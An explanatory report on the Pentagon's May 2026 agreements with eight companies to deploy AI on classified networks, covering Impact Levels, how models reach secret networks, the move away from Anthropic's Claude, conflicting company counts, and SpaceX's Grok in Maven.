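# What SpaceX, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle supply under the Pentagon's May 2026 classified AI agreements

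## The May 1 announcement and how AI reaches a classified network

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) announced agreements with eight technology companies to put their AI on its classified networks, which it keeps apart from the public internet and approves for secret or top secret data. It issued the press release as the War Department, a name that comes from an executive order and that only Congress can make formal.

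The eight companies are in different businesses. SpaceX is a rocket company whose AI division makes the Grok models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. NVIDIA designs chips. Reflection is a startup that builds open models, whose inner workings it publishes for others to run and modify. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle rent out computing power in large data centers. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven.

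The release mostly describes what the AI is for. The Pentagon expects it to "streamline data synthesis" and help troops better understand what is happening around them and make decisions. The release lists three areas of work, which are warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", roughly the office work of running a military. The Pentagon also wants to avoid depending on any single AI vendor. The companies' AI is for "lawful operational use", meaning any operation the law allows.

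Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that it was unclear at the time how the Pentagon would use the tools day to day. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, expected more modest uses than the release described. Interviewed for DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, she called the Pentagon "a world of paper" and expected much of the benefit to come from work on briefing packets, rigid forms and talking points.

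The release has only one sentence on what the eight companies will do. They "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on networks at two security levels, Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7). "Resources" could mean engineers, servers or a software license, and "capabilities" could mean a model or a data center. The Pentagon also calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and renting out data centers is a different business from making one. The release doesn't assign any company a role, and it gives no basis for inferring one from what the company usually sells, such as chips from NVIDIA.

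Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closest to describing a division of labor in a television interview the same day. Breaking Defense, in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), quoted him distinguishing open-source suppliers, "proprietary model companies" and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". The quoted remarks don't place SpaceX, NVIDIA or Oracle in a category, and they don't establish the terms of any agreement.

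All the usage figures in the release come from GenAI.mil, an AI portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for unclassified work only. By the War Department's count, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used the portal in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps). These figures show that people in the military want such tools, but they are not evidence about classified networks.

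The portal began with one model, Gemini. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that he wanted to add more models and extend the portal to IL6 and IL7. Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In September, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used the portal in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

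The count of agents is harder to interpret. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, an anonymous official complained of being unable to build agents on government systems at all. But Pentagon staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them that July. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent".

### The Impact Levels

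IL6 and IL7 belong to a scale that the Pentagon uses to decide which cloud systems may hold which data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's information technology agency, writes the rules. The scale in DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) has four levels, with gaps in the numbering:

- IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control.
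- IL4 covers controlled unclassified information: data that is not secret but that the government still restricts.
- IL5 covers controlled unclassified information that needs additional protection, and includes unclassified systems used for national security. GenAI.mil opened at this level.
- IL6 covers classified information up to secret.

The distinction between IL4 and IL5 may have changed since. The security vendor Armis says DISA revised its rules in July 2025 so that only national security systems qualify for IL5.

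The list does not include IL7. DISA says in the guide that missions above secret must follow other Pentagon policies, which the guide does not cover. An earlier edition of the rules had a section on such data, headed "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy" (*Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History*, 2016).

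Ten years later, reporters still disagreed about what IL7 covers. Breaking Defense called it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop described it as the level for top secret and other highly sensitive information. Federal News Network used the vague phrase "highly restricted data". In *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Martin (2026) put the upper limit of both levels at secret.

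Martin's version is the least plausible, because IL6 already covers information up to secret and a higher level with the same ceiling would have little point. The term most likely means top secret, but this is an inference, since neither the Pentagon's release nor DISA's 2025 guide defines it.

The conditions for IL6, by contrast, are public and strict. Microsoft, which runs a cloud at this level, summarizes the main ones in *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The cloud must have dedicated infrastructure in facilities the government has approved for classified material. Military and other federal customers may share machines, with software keeping them apart, but non-federal customers must be on physically separate ones. The whole installation counts as an enclave of SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data, and may connect to nothing else. DISA also bars foreign nationals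 on the cloud company's staff from accessing the data.

### What has to be in place

Because a SIPRNet computer can connect only to SIPRNet, an analyst using one cannot open the public ChatGPT website, whose servers are on the internet. Anyone who wants to use a model on a secret network has to install the model and everything needed to run it inside that network.

Running a large AI model on a classified network first requires many specialized chips, because ordinary office servers aren't powerful enough. The chips sit in an isolated data center or in a classified cloud region, a group of data centers that a company runs as one unit for cleared government users only. Somebody then has to copy the model's weights onto those machines. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's involvement.

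An analyst can't use a model's weights by themselves. She also needs an application, such as a chat window or a search tool, that turns her request into input for the model and displays the output, and a network link between her desk and the region. If a company agrees to supply only one of these layers, no one can use the AI until the others are in place.

The copy of the model on the classified network also doesn't change when the maker improves its public version. Someone has to transfer new weights for each update, and this continuing work may plausibly be among the unspecified "resources" in the release.

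DISA distinguishes several arrangements by how much the host, the company that runs the model in its data centers, must secure. If the Pentagon rents bare infrastructure, the host secures the servers, storage and physical network, while the Pentagon office in charge of the project secures the operating systems and applications it installs. If the Pentagon buys finished software as a service, the host secures everything up to and including the application, and the Pentagon looks after its data and its users' accounts. Other arrangements fall in between. "Cloud provider" is the obvious label for three of the eight companies, but it doesn't show how much of the system each one provides.

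### One prompt, from desk to chip and back

Suppose an intelligence analyst has forty secret reports on ship movements and wants to know where they contradict one another. She logs in to a SIPRNet computer with her government credentials and types her question into an application. This may be a company's product, such as Maven, which the data-analysis firm Palantir supplies to the military, or a Pentagon portal similar to GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon offers for unclassified work. The application fetches the reports and combines them with her question into one long text.

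The text leaves her computer over SIPRNet, the government's own network. It enters the cloud through a controlled gateway, which DISA calls an internal cloud access point, and reaches the isolated region, which a cloud company hosts.

The host's servers hold a copy of the weights, which came from a model maker. Software on the servers cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The chips then use the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The company that designed the chips may well have sold them long before this exchange and have no part in it or knowledge of it.

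The answer goes back by the same route, and the application shows it to the analyst, who still has to check it against the reports. If the system also stores the conversation, DISA's rules call for encrypting it with keys that only the Pentagon controls, so that the host's employees cannot simply read the files on their own machines.

Each layer in this example has a different supplier, but one company can supply several layers. Google, for instance, makes a model and runs data centers. A company can also be on the Pentagon's list for something other than its best-known product, so other evidence is needed to establish which layers SpaceX or NVIDIA supplies.

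The military has already replaced the AI model in Palantir's Maven while keeping the application. Claude, Anthropic's model, had been used on classified networks through Maven. Michael told a group of reporters, including Vincent, that by September 2026 people were using Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven. He said that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, and that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified systems had made the same change.

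The reason was a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic had been the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network. It insisted on contract terms restricting uses of Claude associated with mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that Claude be available for all lawful purposes. In letters dated March 3, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American company, as the law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Six days later Anthropic sued in two federal courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts have split. In late August a judge in Northern California ruled against the designation, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply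 chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge held that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and barred it from enforcing measures meant to cut the company off from federal work, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it likely that the full court would agree, since it had reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases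 since 2018. As of early December 2026 the request appears to be undecided, which leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in force.

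## Agreement, contract, authorization and deployment

On May 1, SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) described the agreements as procurement contracts and had the companies' products reaching users through GenAI.mil. Neither point follows from the Pentagon's release, which is about agreements and classified networks, while GenAI.mil was an unclassified portal. The mix-up is easy to make, because four things normally have to be in place before an analyst on a secret network can use a company's AI, and news reports ran them together:

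- An agreement settles the terms on which the Pentagon may use a company's product. "Lawful operational use" is one such term. An agreement need not commit anyone to buy or deliver anything.
- A funded contract commits the Pentagon to pay for particular work or a particular product.
- An authorization is the government's formal approval for a system to handle data at a given Impact Level. It covers a system and not a company, and approval at IL5 doesn't carry over to IL6.
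- A deployment is a working installation. The weights are on approved machines, and cleared users can put questions to the model and get answers.

A company can reach any of these four stages without reaching the next. It may agree on terms with the Pentagon while lawyers for both sides are still working out price and schedule. A company with a contract may spend a year building prototypes on unclassified machines. An authorized system may go unused because nobody has connected it to an application that analysts use.

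Even before the May announcement, a Pentagon contract did not guarantee authorization for classified use. From July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) each held a contract with the same maximum value. However, Claude was the only model authorized for classified settings until early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Claude reached those settings only through Palantir's Maven, so even a deployed model may depend on another company's product.

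### What was known in May 2026

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract and that others were still finalizing the details. An official gave a similar account in the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, saying that some had active contracts and that formal contracts with the others were still to come. Neither report names the companies in either group.

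Bloomberg's reporting does not settle which companies were already on contract and which were still finalizing details. Its story, carried by Advisor Perspectives, listed NVIDIA, Microsoft, Reflection and Amazon as having newly struck agreements, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google as having reached similar ones a little earlier. Two unnamed officials told Bloomberg that the talks with AWS ran late into Thursday, the night before the announcement, which left little time to write a contract. The newcomers may therefore have been the ones still finalizing details. But Bloomberg also reported that many of the companies already supplied AI tools to the military, and that defense officials had been trying since the fall of 2025 to widen the terms of use. A company like AWS could have been on contract for years, with the new agreement changing only what the Pentagon was allowed to do.

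The companies' authorization status is even less clear. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for IL6 and IL7. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization or whether some were on expedited paths toward it, and Pentagon spokespeople didn't respond to its request for more information. DefenseScoop's caution seems justified, because the release uses the future tense (the companies "will provide resources") and "approved" may have meant only that Pentagon leaders had decided to let the companies in.

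Formal approval can also be slow, even for less sensitive data. In mid-June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in "early July", Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It arrived for unclassified work on August 31, after what Tucker (2026) described in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing.

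OpenAI was the clearest of the listed companies about deployment. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that its tools were still being installed on classified networks and were not yet running there, although it had signed an agreement covering them earlier in the year. OpenAI also said that the May 1 announcement referred to this earlier agreement, according to the Miami Herald.

Emil Michael seemed to contradict this. Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'*, an item on an investor site, reports him saying that the Pentagon had already deployed xAI and OpenAI models and was benchmarking them against what it had used before. The item doesn't specify a network. Both statements can be true if Michael meant trial installations or unclassified systems, and the benchmarking suggests trials. A month later, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's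 Claude* (2026) still described the Pentagon as testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for its classified systems.

The announcements gave no availability date for any model and no payment amounts. Breaking Defense wrote that they left open how much the companies were being paid, "if anything". That qualification is fair because an agreement on terms may involve no payment. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking the Pentagon for the text of the contracts (Warren, 2026).

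### The July 2025 contracts

The figure of $200 million per company that often appears beside the May 1 agreements comes from an earlier set of awards, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced on July 14, 2025. CDAO (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the recipients and set a ceiling of $200 million on each award. The companies were to develop workflows built on AI agents. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon didn't specify the missions but had shown interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection.

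A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract, and actual spending may be far lower. The four companies were to compete for task orders, which are orders for specific pieces of work, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). In the spring of 2026, the largest federal payout to OpenAI on public record was $3.5 million, less than 2% of the ceiling, from a contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch (Poulson, *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). Poulson also complained that the federal procurement database had become less transparent and less accurate. The public record may therefore be missing payments, so it is weak evidence of what the Pentagon has spent.

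Much more is known about what the contracts required, because the news site The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Much of the rest was advice. The companies would brief officials on their models' performance and the direction of the technology, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks and take part in tabletop exercises (simulated scenarios that participants talk through). In return, the Pentagon could share test data and briefings on its operations. A company could do all of this without having a model on a classified network.

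A series of amendments links the project to the May 2026 agreements. The Pentagon added new deliverables as the project went on, but redacted their descriptions before releasing the documents. Early in 2026 it sought to extend the work to classified networks. The Intercept reported that after Anthropic refused to sign without its restrictions on use, the Pentagon quickly reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI.

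OpenAI's follow-up is the only one whose text The Intercept had obtained by September. It is an amendment, dated February 27, 2026, to the contract from the previous summer. Under one clause, OpenAI places its own engineers with the military to help government staff install and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The "resources" in the May 1 release therefore probably include people, at least for OpenAI.

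OpenAI's contract came first, and the agreement on classified use followed seven months later. Nine weeks after that, the product still wasn't running on a classified network. The May 1 announcement publicly described an arrangement that had already been in place since February. The same may be true of Google and of SpaceX, through xAI, but their follow-up documents were not yet public when The Intercept published.

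Even a document from the Pentagon's own files may not show what the parties agreed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concerns an earlier amendment, P00003, which called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. A separate document, signed by both sides and dated February 6, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an amendment with that number. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that told The Intercept that it was not the final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon promised to release the correct document but gave no date.

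Of the five companies, the $200 million figure applies only to SpaceX, through xAI, which was one of the four recipients in July 2025. NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were not recipients, so the figure does not indicate what the Pentagon might pay them.

### The move away from Claude

At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, which set a deadline for getting other models running. Michael had already warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about relying on one supplier. Fortune quoted him recalling the warning as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon".

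The six months ran out around the end of August. On September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of the move was complete and expected the rest, none of it in Maven, to follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. If his estimate was right, the Pentagon was a few weeks late. The 90% was a rough guess, and he didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. It also measures only how far the Pentagon had moved off Anthropic, so it can't show how much any one replacement was being used.

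A month later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further. "It's already been replaced," he said of Anthropic's AI on CBS's *Face the Nation* on October 11, adding that the change had had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both men have a stake in the story, since Michael has publicly opposed Anthropic in the dispute and Palantir sells Maven. But their accounts agree, and Sankar is well placed to know about Maven, though less so about the last tenth, which Michael said lay outside Palantir's work. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. If that use continued into the fall, the Pentagon had not completely replaced Anthropic's AI.

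At least one replacement model was probably in use on classified systems before ChatGPT or Grok was available on GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. Michael said the Maven switch happened "months" before September, while ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal only on August 31. This order was possible because each system has its own approval and its own installation. Vincent pointed out that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary with the workspace.

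Of the five companies, the evidence of a product in classified use is strongest for SpaceX. Michael said people working in Maven had found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. He didn't name an Impact Level, but Maven runs on classified networks, which start at IL6, so Grok was most likely running at IL6 or above by September.

The evidence for NVIDIA is thinner. Sankar said that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, and that application developers choose among them. He didn't specify a network, so Nemotron could be handling secret reports every day or could be available but rarely used.

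Michael and Sankar were talking about models, and neither mentioned a product from Microsoft, AWS or Oracle. One or more of the three may well be hosting the new models, since the weights must be stored in someone's data center. But hosting them would not show what the May agreements changed, because companies such as Microsoft already ran clouds for classified data before 2026.

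## Why reports counted seven companies or eight

News reports list either seven or eight companies as having signed the May 1 agreements, depending on whether they include Oracle. The Pentagon named seven companies in its press release that morning and added Oracle as the eighth a few hours later, but many news outlets never updated their first stories.

### The order of events on May 1

The Pentagon put out its release early in the day. The Miami Herald's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a reprint of a Reuters story, is time-stamped 8:11 am and already lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. Emil Michael's office also announced the agreements on X, calling them "just the latest initiative" in its push to put AI first, according to BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies*.

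Michael didn't mention Oracle in the remarks that Breaking Defense quoted from his television interview that morning. That omission means little, because the Pentagon had probably not yet announced that Oracle was taking part.

Later in the day his office posted on X that Oracle had "officially agreed to join the list" of companies deploying AI on the classified networks. None of the reports gives the exact time of the post, but it went up by 4:05 pm. Breaking Defense updated its story at 1:05 pm and 4:05 pm, and explained in a single note that it had added more details from the Pentagon and the news about Oracle.

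Oracle's share price also indicates that the post appeared before 4 pm on Friday, when the New York Stock Exchange closes. Tech Observer's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI sign deals to deploy AI on Pentagon classified networks* reports that the shares rose about 7% on the news during that day's trading. Breaking Defense wrote that Oracle joined "just hours later" than the others, so the post most likely appeared between late morning and mid-afternoon.

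Oracle (2026) published its own press release the same day, with a headline in which the Pentagon announces the agreement. Much of the text closely follows the Pentagon's, including the phrase "AI-first fighting force" and the same three areas of work. It quotes Michael welcoming "the War Department's agreement with Oracle" as a source of infrastructure for running AI.

The Pentagon also edited its own release without noting the change. A military news site reposted the original text on May 3, crediting the Pentagon's press office. The text now on the War Department's website differs from that copy of the War Department (2026) release in only three places. "Seven" became "eight", and Oracle now appears at the end of both the list of companies that entered into agreements and the list of companies that "will provide resources" at IL6 and IL7.

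The Pentagon almost certainly made these changes on May 1, because DefenseScoop cited the release that day for a list of eight companies. Readers who now check an early story against the Pentagon's website may think the reporter miscounted, but the reporter copied the number correctly.

Neither the Pentagon nor Oracle said why Oracle came later than the others, and no report explains it, so any explanation is guesswork from the wording and timing. Oracle's talks may have run over, since those with AWS also continued until the night before the announcement. The word "officially" in the X post hints that Oracle had already agreed informally. Oracle also had a release ready within the day, with a quotation from Michael, which suggests some preparation. It seems less likely that the morning release left Oracle out by mistake, since Michael's office would then have had no reason to write that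 Oracle had "agreed to join".

### How news outlets counted

Outlets that wrote early and didn't return to the story kept the number seven. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026), in Military Times, listed seven companies. The same seven appeared in The Washington Times (2026), the Seattle technology news site GeekWire, and Valinsky's CNN story, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. None of these stories mentions Oracle.

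Reporters who worked from the rewritten release counted eight companies. MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms* and UPI's *Pentagon reaches deals with eight AI companies for military development* both list Oracle with the others, without indicating that it joined late.

At least one outlet changed its headline and text. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* ends with an editor's note that the article now reflects Oracle's addition to the Pentagon's press release. Its web address still has a 7 in it, presumably from the first headline. The surviving copy of the release's original text suggests that the Pentagon changed the release, and the editor's note is independent evidence that it did.

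In other stories the update is only partial:

- The Hill's *Major AI firms ink deals for Pentagon’s classified systems* (2026) opens with eight companies, names seven in the next sentence, and adds further down that the Pentagon "later said Oracle is also part of the deal".
- Federal News Network lists seven companies in one paragraph and brings the total to eight in the next.
- Tech Observer counts eight companies, but names only seven when it describes who will provide resources at IL6 and IL7. A reader could take this to mean that Oracle's agreement doesn't cover those levels. More likely, the writer took that sentence from the morning release.
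- NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026), with a time stamp of 4:29 pm, says there are seven companies and then names eight, including Oracle. Somebody probably updated the list and forgot the number.

NTD's article also cites an April 13 DISA notice that defines IL7, whose meaning is disputed, as "Top-Secret". The notice is better evidence for that reading than anything in the Pentagon's release.

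The Miami Herald's website has both counts. It carries the early Reuters story with seven companies, UPI's story with eight, and the syndicated story about "tech titans," in which the Herald also counted eight. Newspapers often publish stories from several news agencies without reconciling them.

A later story's count isn't necessarily more reliable, either. SiliconANGLE's article is time-stamped 5:11 pm, at least an hour after Breaking Defense reported the news about Oracle, but still gives the total as seven. It cites GeekWire for some facts and may have taken the number from there or from the morning release.

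News outlets kept reporting seven companies for days. On May 2, a news site in the United Arab Emirates ran the Associated Press story *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026), which counts seven. The San Mateo Daily Journal in California also ran the agency's story, under the headline *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Taps Seven AI Firms for Classified Networks* (2026) followed on May 3. GigaLaw's news digest still gave the same figure on May 6, in *Seven AI Companies Agree to Deploy Tech on Pentagon Networks*.

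Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*, written for the trade site eWeek on May 5, counted seven companies by adding the four in his headline, which he counted as new, to OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, which had reached agreements earlier. His total matches the morning release but omits Oracle, which had been on the Pentagon's list for four days.

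### The headline that counted six

The lowest total is in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), which appeared at 8:51 am, when the Pentagon's release named seven companies. The article mentions all seven, but it describes deals with six "as well as with Google, as reported earlier this week". According to the Reuters story, the technology news site The Information had reported Google's agreement on Tuesday, April 28, so the Examiner apparently left Google out of its count because that deal was already known.

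The Examiner included OpenAI and SpaceX in its six, although both also had earlier agreements for classified use, SpaceX through xAI. Leaving out every company with an earlier agreement would have left four, the four Curry named in his headline.

The headline on the Emirati copy of the Associated Press story also names six companies, but it includes Google and leaves out the startup Reflection. The article's own count is seven.

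### Whether Oracle's agreement was different

The timing of the stories explains most of the disagreement, but somebody may also have disputed Oracle's participation, or Oracle may have signed a different kind of agreement.

If Oracle's inclusion had been disputed, the coverage would probably include a denial from the Pentagon, a correction, or a quote from an official who doubted that Oracle had signed. It includes none of these. The Pentagon and Oracle announced the agreement on the same day, and a later saved copy of the War Department's release still lists Oracle. Most of the stories that count seven companies don't mention Oracle, and none disputes its place on the list.

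There is slightly more evidence that Oracle's agreement was of a different kind. International Relations Insights & Analysis (2026), in *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems*, counted seven companies and wrote that the Pentagon had mentioned working with Oracle "in a parallel announcement". Oracle's press release could support that reading, because it describes the agreement as covering "lawful use", where the Pentagon wrote "lawful operational use". Its headline also refers to "classified cloud networks", and it mentions IL6 only as one of the levels at which Oracle already runs cloud regions.

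The Pentagon's rewritten release is stronger evidence, because the Pentagon is a party to all eight agreements. It uses the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight companies, including Oracle, and says all eight will provide resources at IL6 and IL7. The X post also describes Oracle as joining an existing list. Oracle's shorter phrase may be loose wording, since International Relations Insights & Analysis and Curry both wrote "any lawful use" when describing the other companies' agreements.

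The texts of most of the agreements are not public, so Oracle's terms may differ from Microsoft's or NVIDIA's. But the original seven agreements probably weren't identical either. OpenAI's was months older than AWS's, and an unnamed person familiar with one company's agreement told the Associated Press that it included language on human oversight of AI systems that act on their own. If different terms were enough to exclude Oracle, they could also exclude some of the original seven.

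Eight is the number of agreements, not funded contracts. Oracle, which joined only that day, may well have been among the companies still finalizing details.

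## SpaceX: the Grok models

SpaceX builds rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. It is on the Pentagon's list of AI companies because it owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models.

SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. "effective February 2, 2026", according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. The deal also gave SpaceX the social network X, which xAI had bought the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that Musk signed the announcement on SpaceX's website, and that people familiar with the deal valued xAI at $250 billion.

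Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* calls the merger "all-stock", meaning that SpaceX paid in its own shares. xAI continued to exist as a limited liability company. Two weeks after the deal, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) described xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX.

That makes SpaceX a model maker in the May 1 agreements. The company's own filing defines a frontier model as a leading-edge large language model "such as Grok". In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called Grok a "proprietary" model, which puts SpaceX among the "proprietary model companies" in Emil Michael's rough division of the suppliers.

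Calling SpaceX an infrastructure partner is therefore misleading, although it owns a lot of infrastructure. Its Colossus data centers are in and around Memphis, Tennessee, and it describes the newer ones as part of a cluster for training AI, and training is part of a model maker's work. There is no public evidence that SpaceX's data centers meet the conditions for hosting classified data, and another company may well host Grok on the classified networks.

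### From xAI's agreements to SpaceX's name on the list

The Pentagon was dealing with xAI before SpaceX owned it. xAI was one of the four companies that won contracts in July 2025, and in December it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil. Officials said that month that Grok would soon join Gemini on the portal, according to Vincent. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that Grok would be on all the Pentagon's networks, including the classified ones.

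An agreement on classified use followed in late February. The news site Axios reported it first, citing one anonymous defense official, according to NBC News' *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks*. SpaceX had owned xAI for three weeks by then, but reporters still described the deal as xAI's.

The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on February 27 that xAI had agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios, which Anthropic had refused to do. More than two weeks later, NBC News still described it as unclear whether xAI's deal allowed a wider range of uses than the contract Anthropic had proposed. The Journal's account is more likely, because it fits the standard the Pentagon announced for all the companies in May. But the text of xAI's agreement isn't public,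 so it could contain unreported limits.

On May 1 the Pentagon listed SpaceX and didn't mention xAI separately, most likely because SpaceX now owns xAI. The agreement is probably xAI's from February, perhaps with amendments. Bloomberg had also reported that SpaceX was among the companies that reached agreements before the final round of talks. In her July letter to Hegseth, Warren listed "SpaceX (which now includes xAI)" among the eight companies and asked how xAI's February terms differed from those of May 1. Without an answer, it's impossible to tell whether SpaceX agreed to anything new in May.

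### Grok on GenAI.mil and in Maven

Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, more than eight months after officials said it would come soon. In its press release, the Department of War called the product "Starshield AI's Grok for Government" and gave its security level as IL5.

Users can choose Auto, Fast or Expert mode. They can also keep long-running projects and save "playbooks", reusable instructions meant to preserve what experienced staff know. The Pentagon's examples of how the product can be used are fairly ordinary: equipment buyers doing market research and logisticians managing supply chains.

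None of this shows that Grok was running on a classified network. The best evidence for that comes from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in Mississippi, alleging that the gas turbines powering its data centers lack the required permits. On June 15 the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. The Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) attaches Stanley's statement and quotes it at length.

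Stanley called Grok one of "just three" advanced proprietary models suitable for important operations on secret and top secret networks. The other two are probably ChatGPT and Gemini, since OpenAI and Google were the other model makers that had reached follow-up agreements with the Pentagon. A suitable model isn't necessarily authorized or installed, but Stanley also wrote that the military had a version of Grok, called the Grok Gov Model, in use in Maven. According to Spill, a little-known news site, Stanley described this version as relying on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products.

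His most striking claim concerned Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, in which American forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Justice Department presented Grok as having made this possible. Fields (2026) interpreted the statement the same way in *Pentagon AI chief*, a story for The Hill.

Stanley's wording seems to have been more careful. In the passages that Spill and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quote, he credited Maven, the military's targeting and battlefield data system, with enabling the strikes, and Grok with making operations more efficient. The difference matters because the language model is only one component of Maven. eWeek also noted that the filing doesn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

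The timing is also uncertain, since Spill reports that the statement gives no specific dates for the military's use of the technology. Maven ran on Claude before it ran on other models, so Claude may have handled some of the work during the strikes. Stanley also had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance, because the government wanted the court to end a case that threatened xAI's power supply.

Even so, his statement is strong evidence that Grok was in classified use, because he was in charge of the Pentagon's AI and described Grok under oath as already working inside Maven. That use probably began by mid-June at the latest, three months before Michael told reporters about it.

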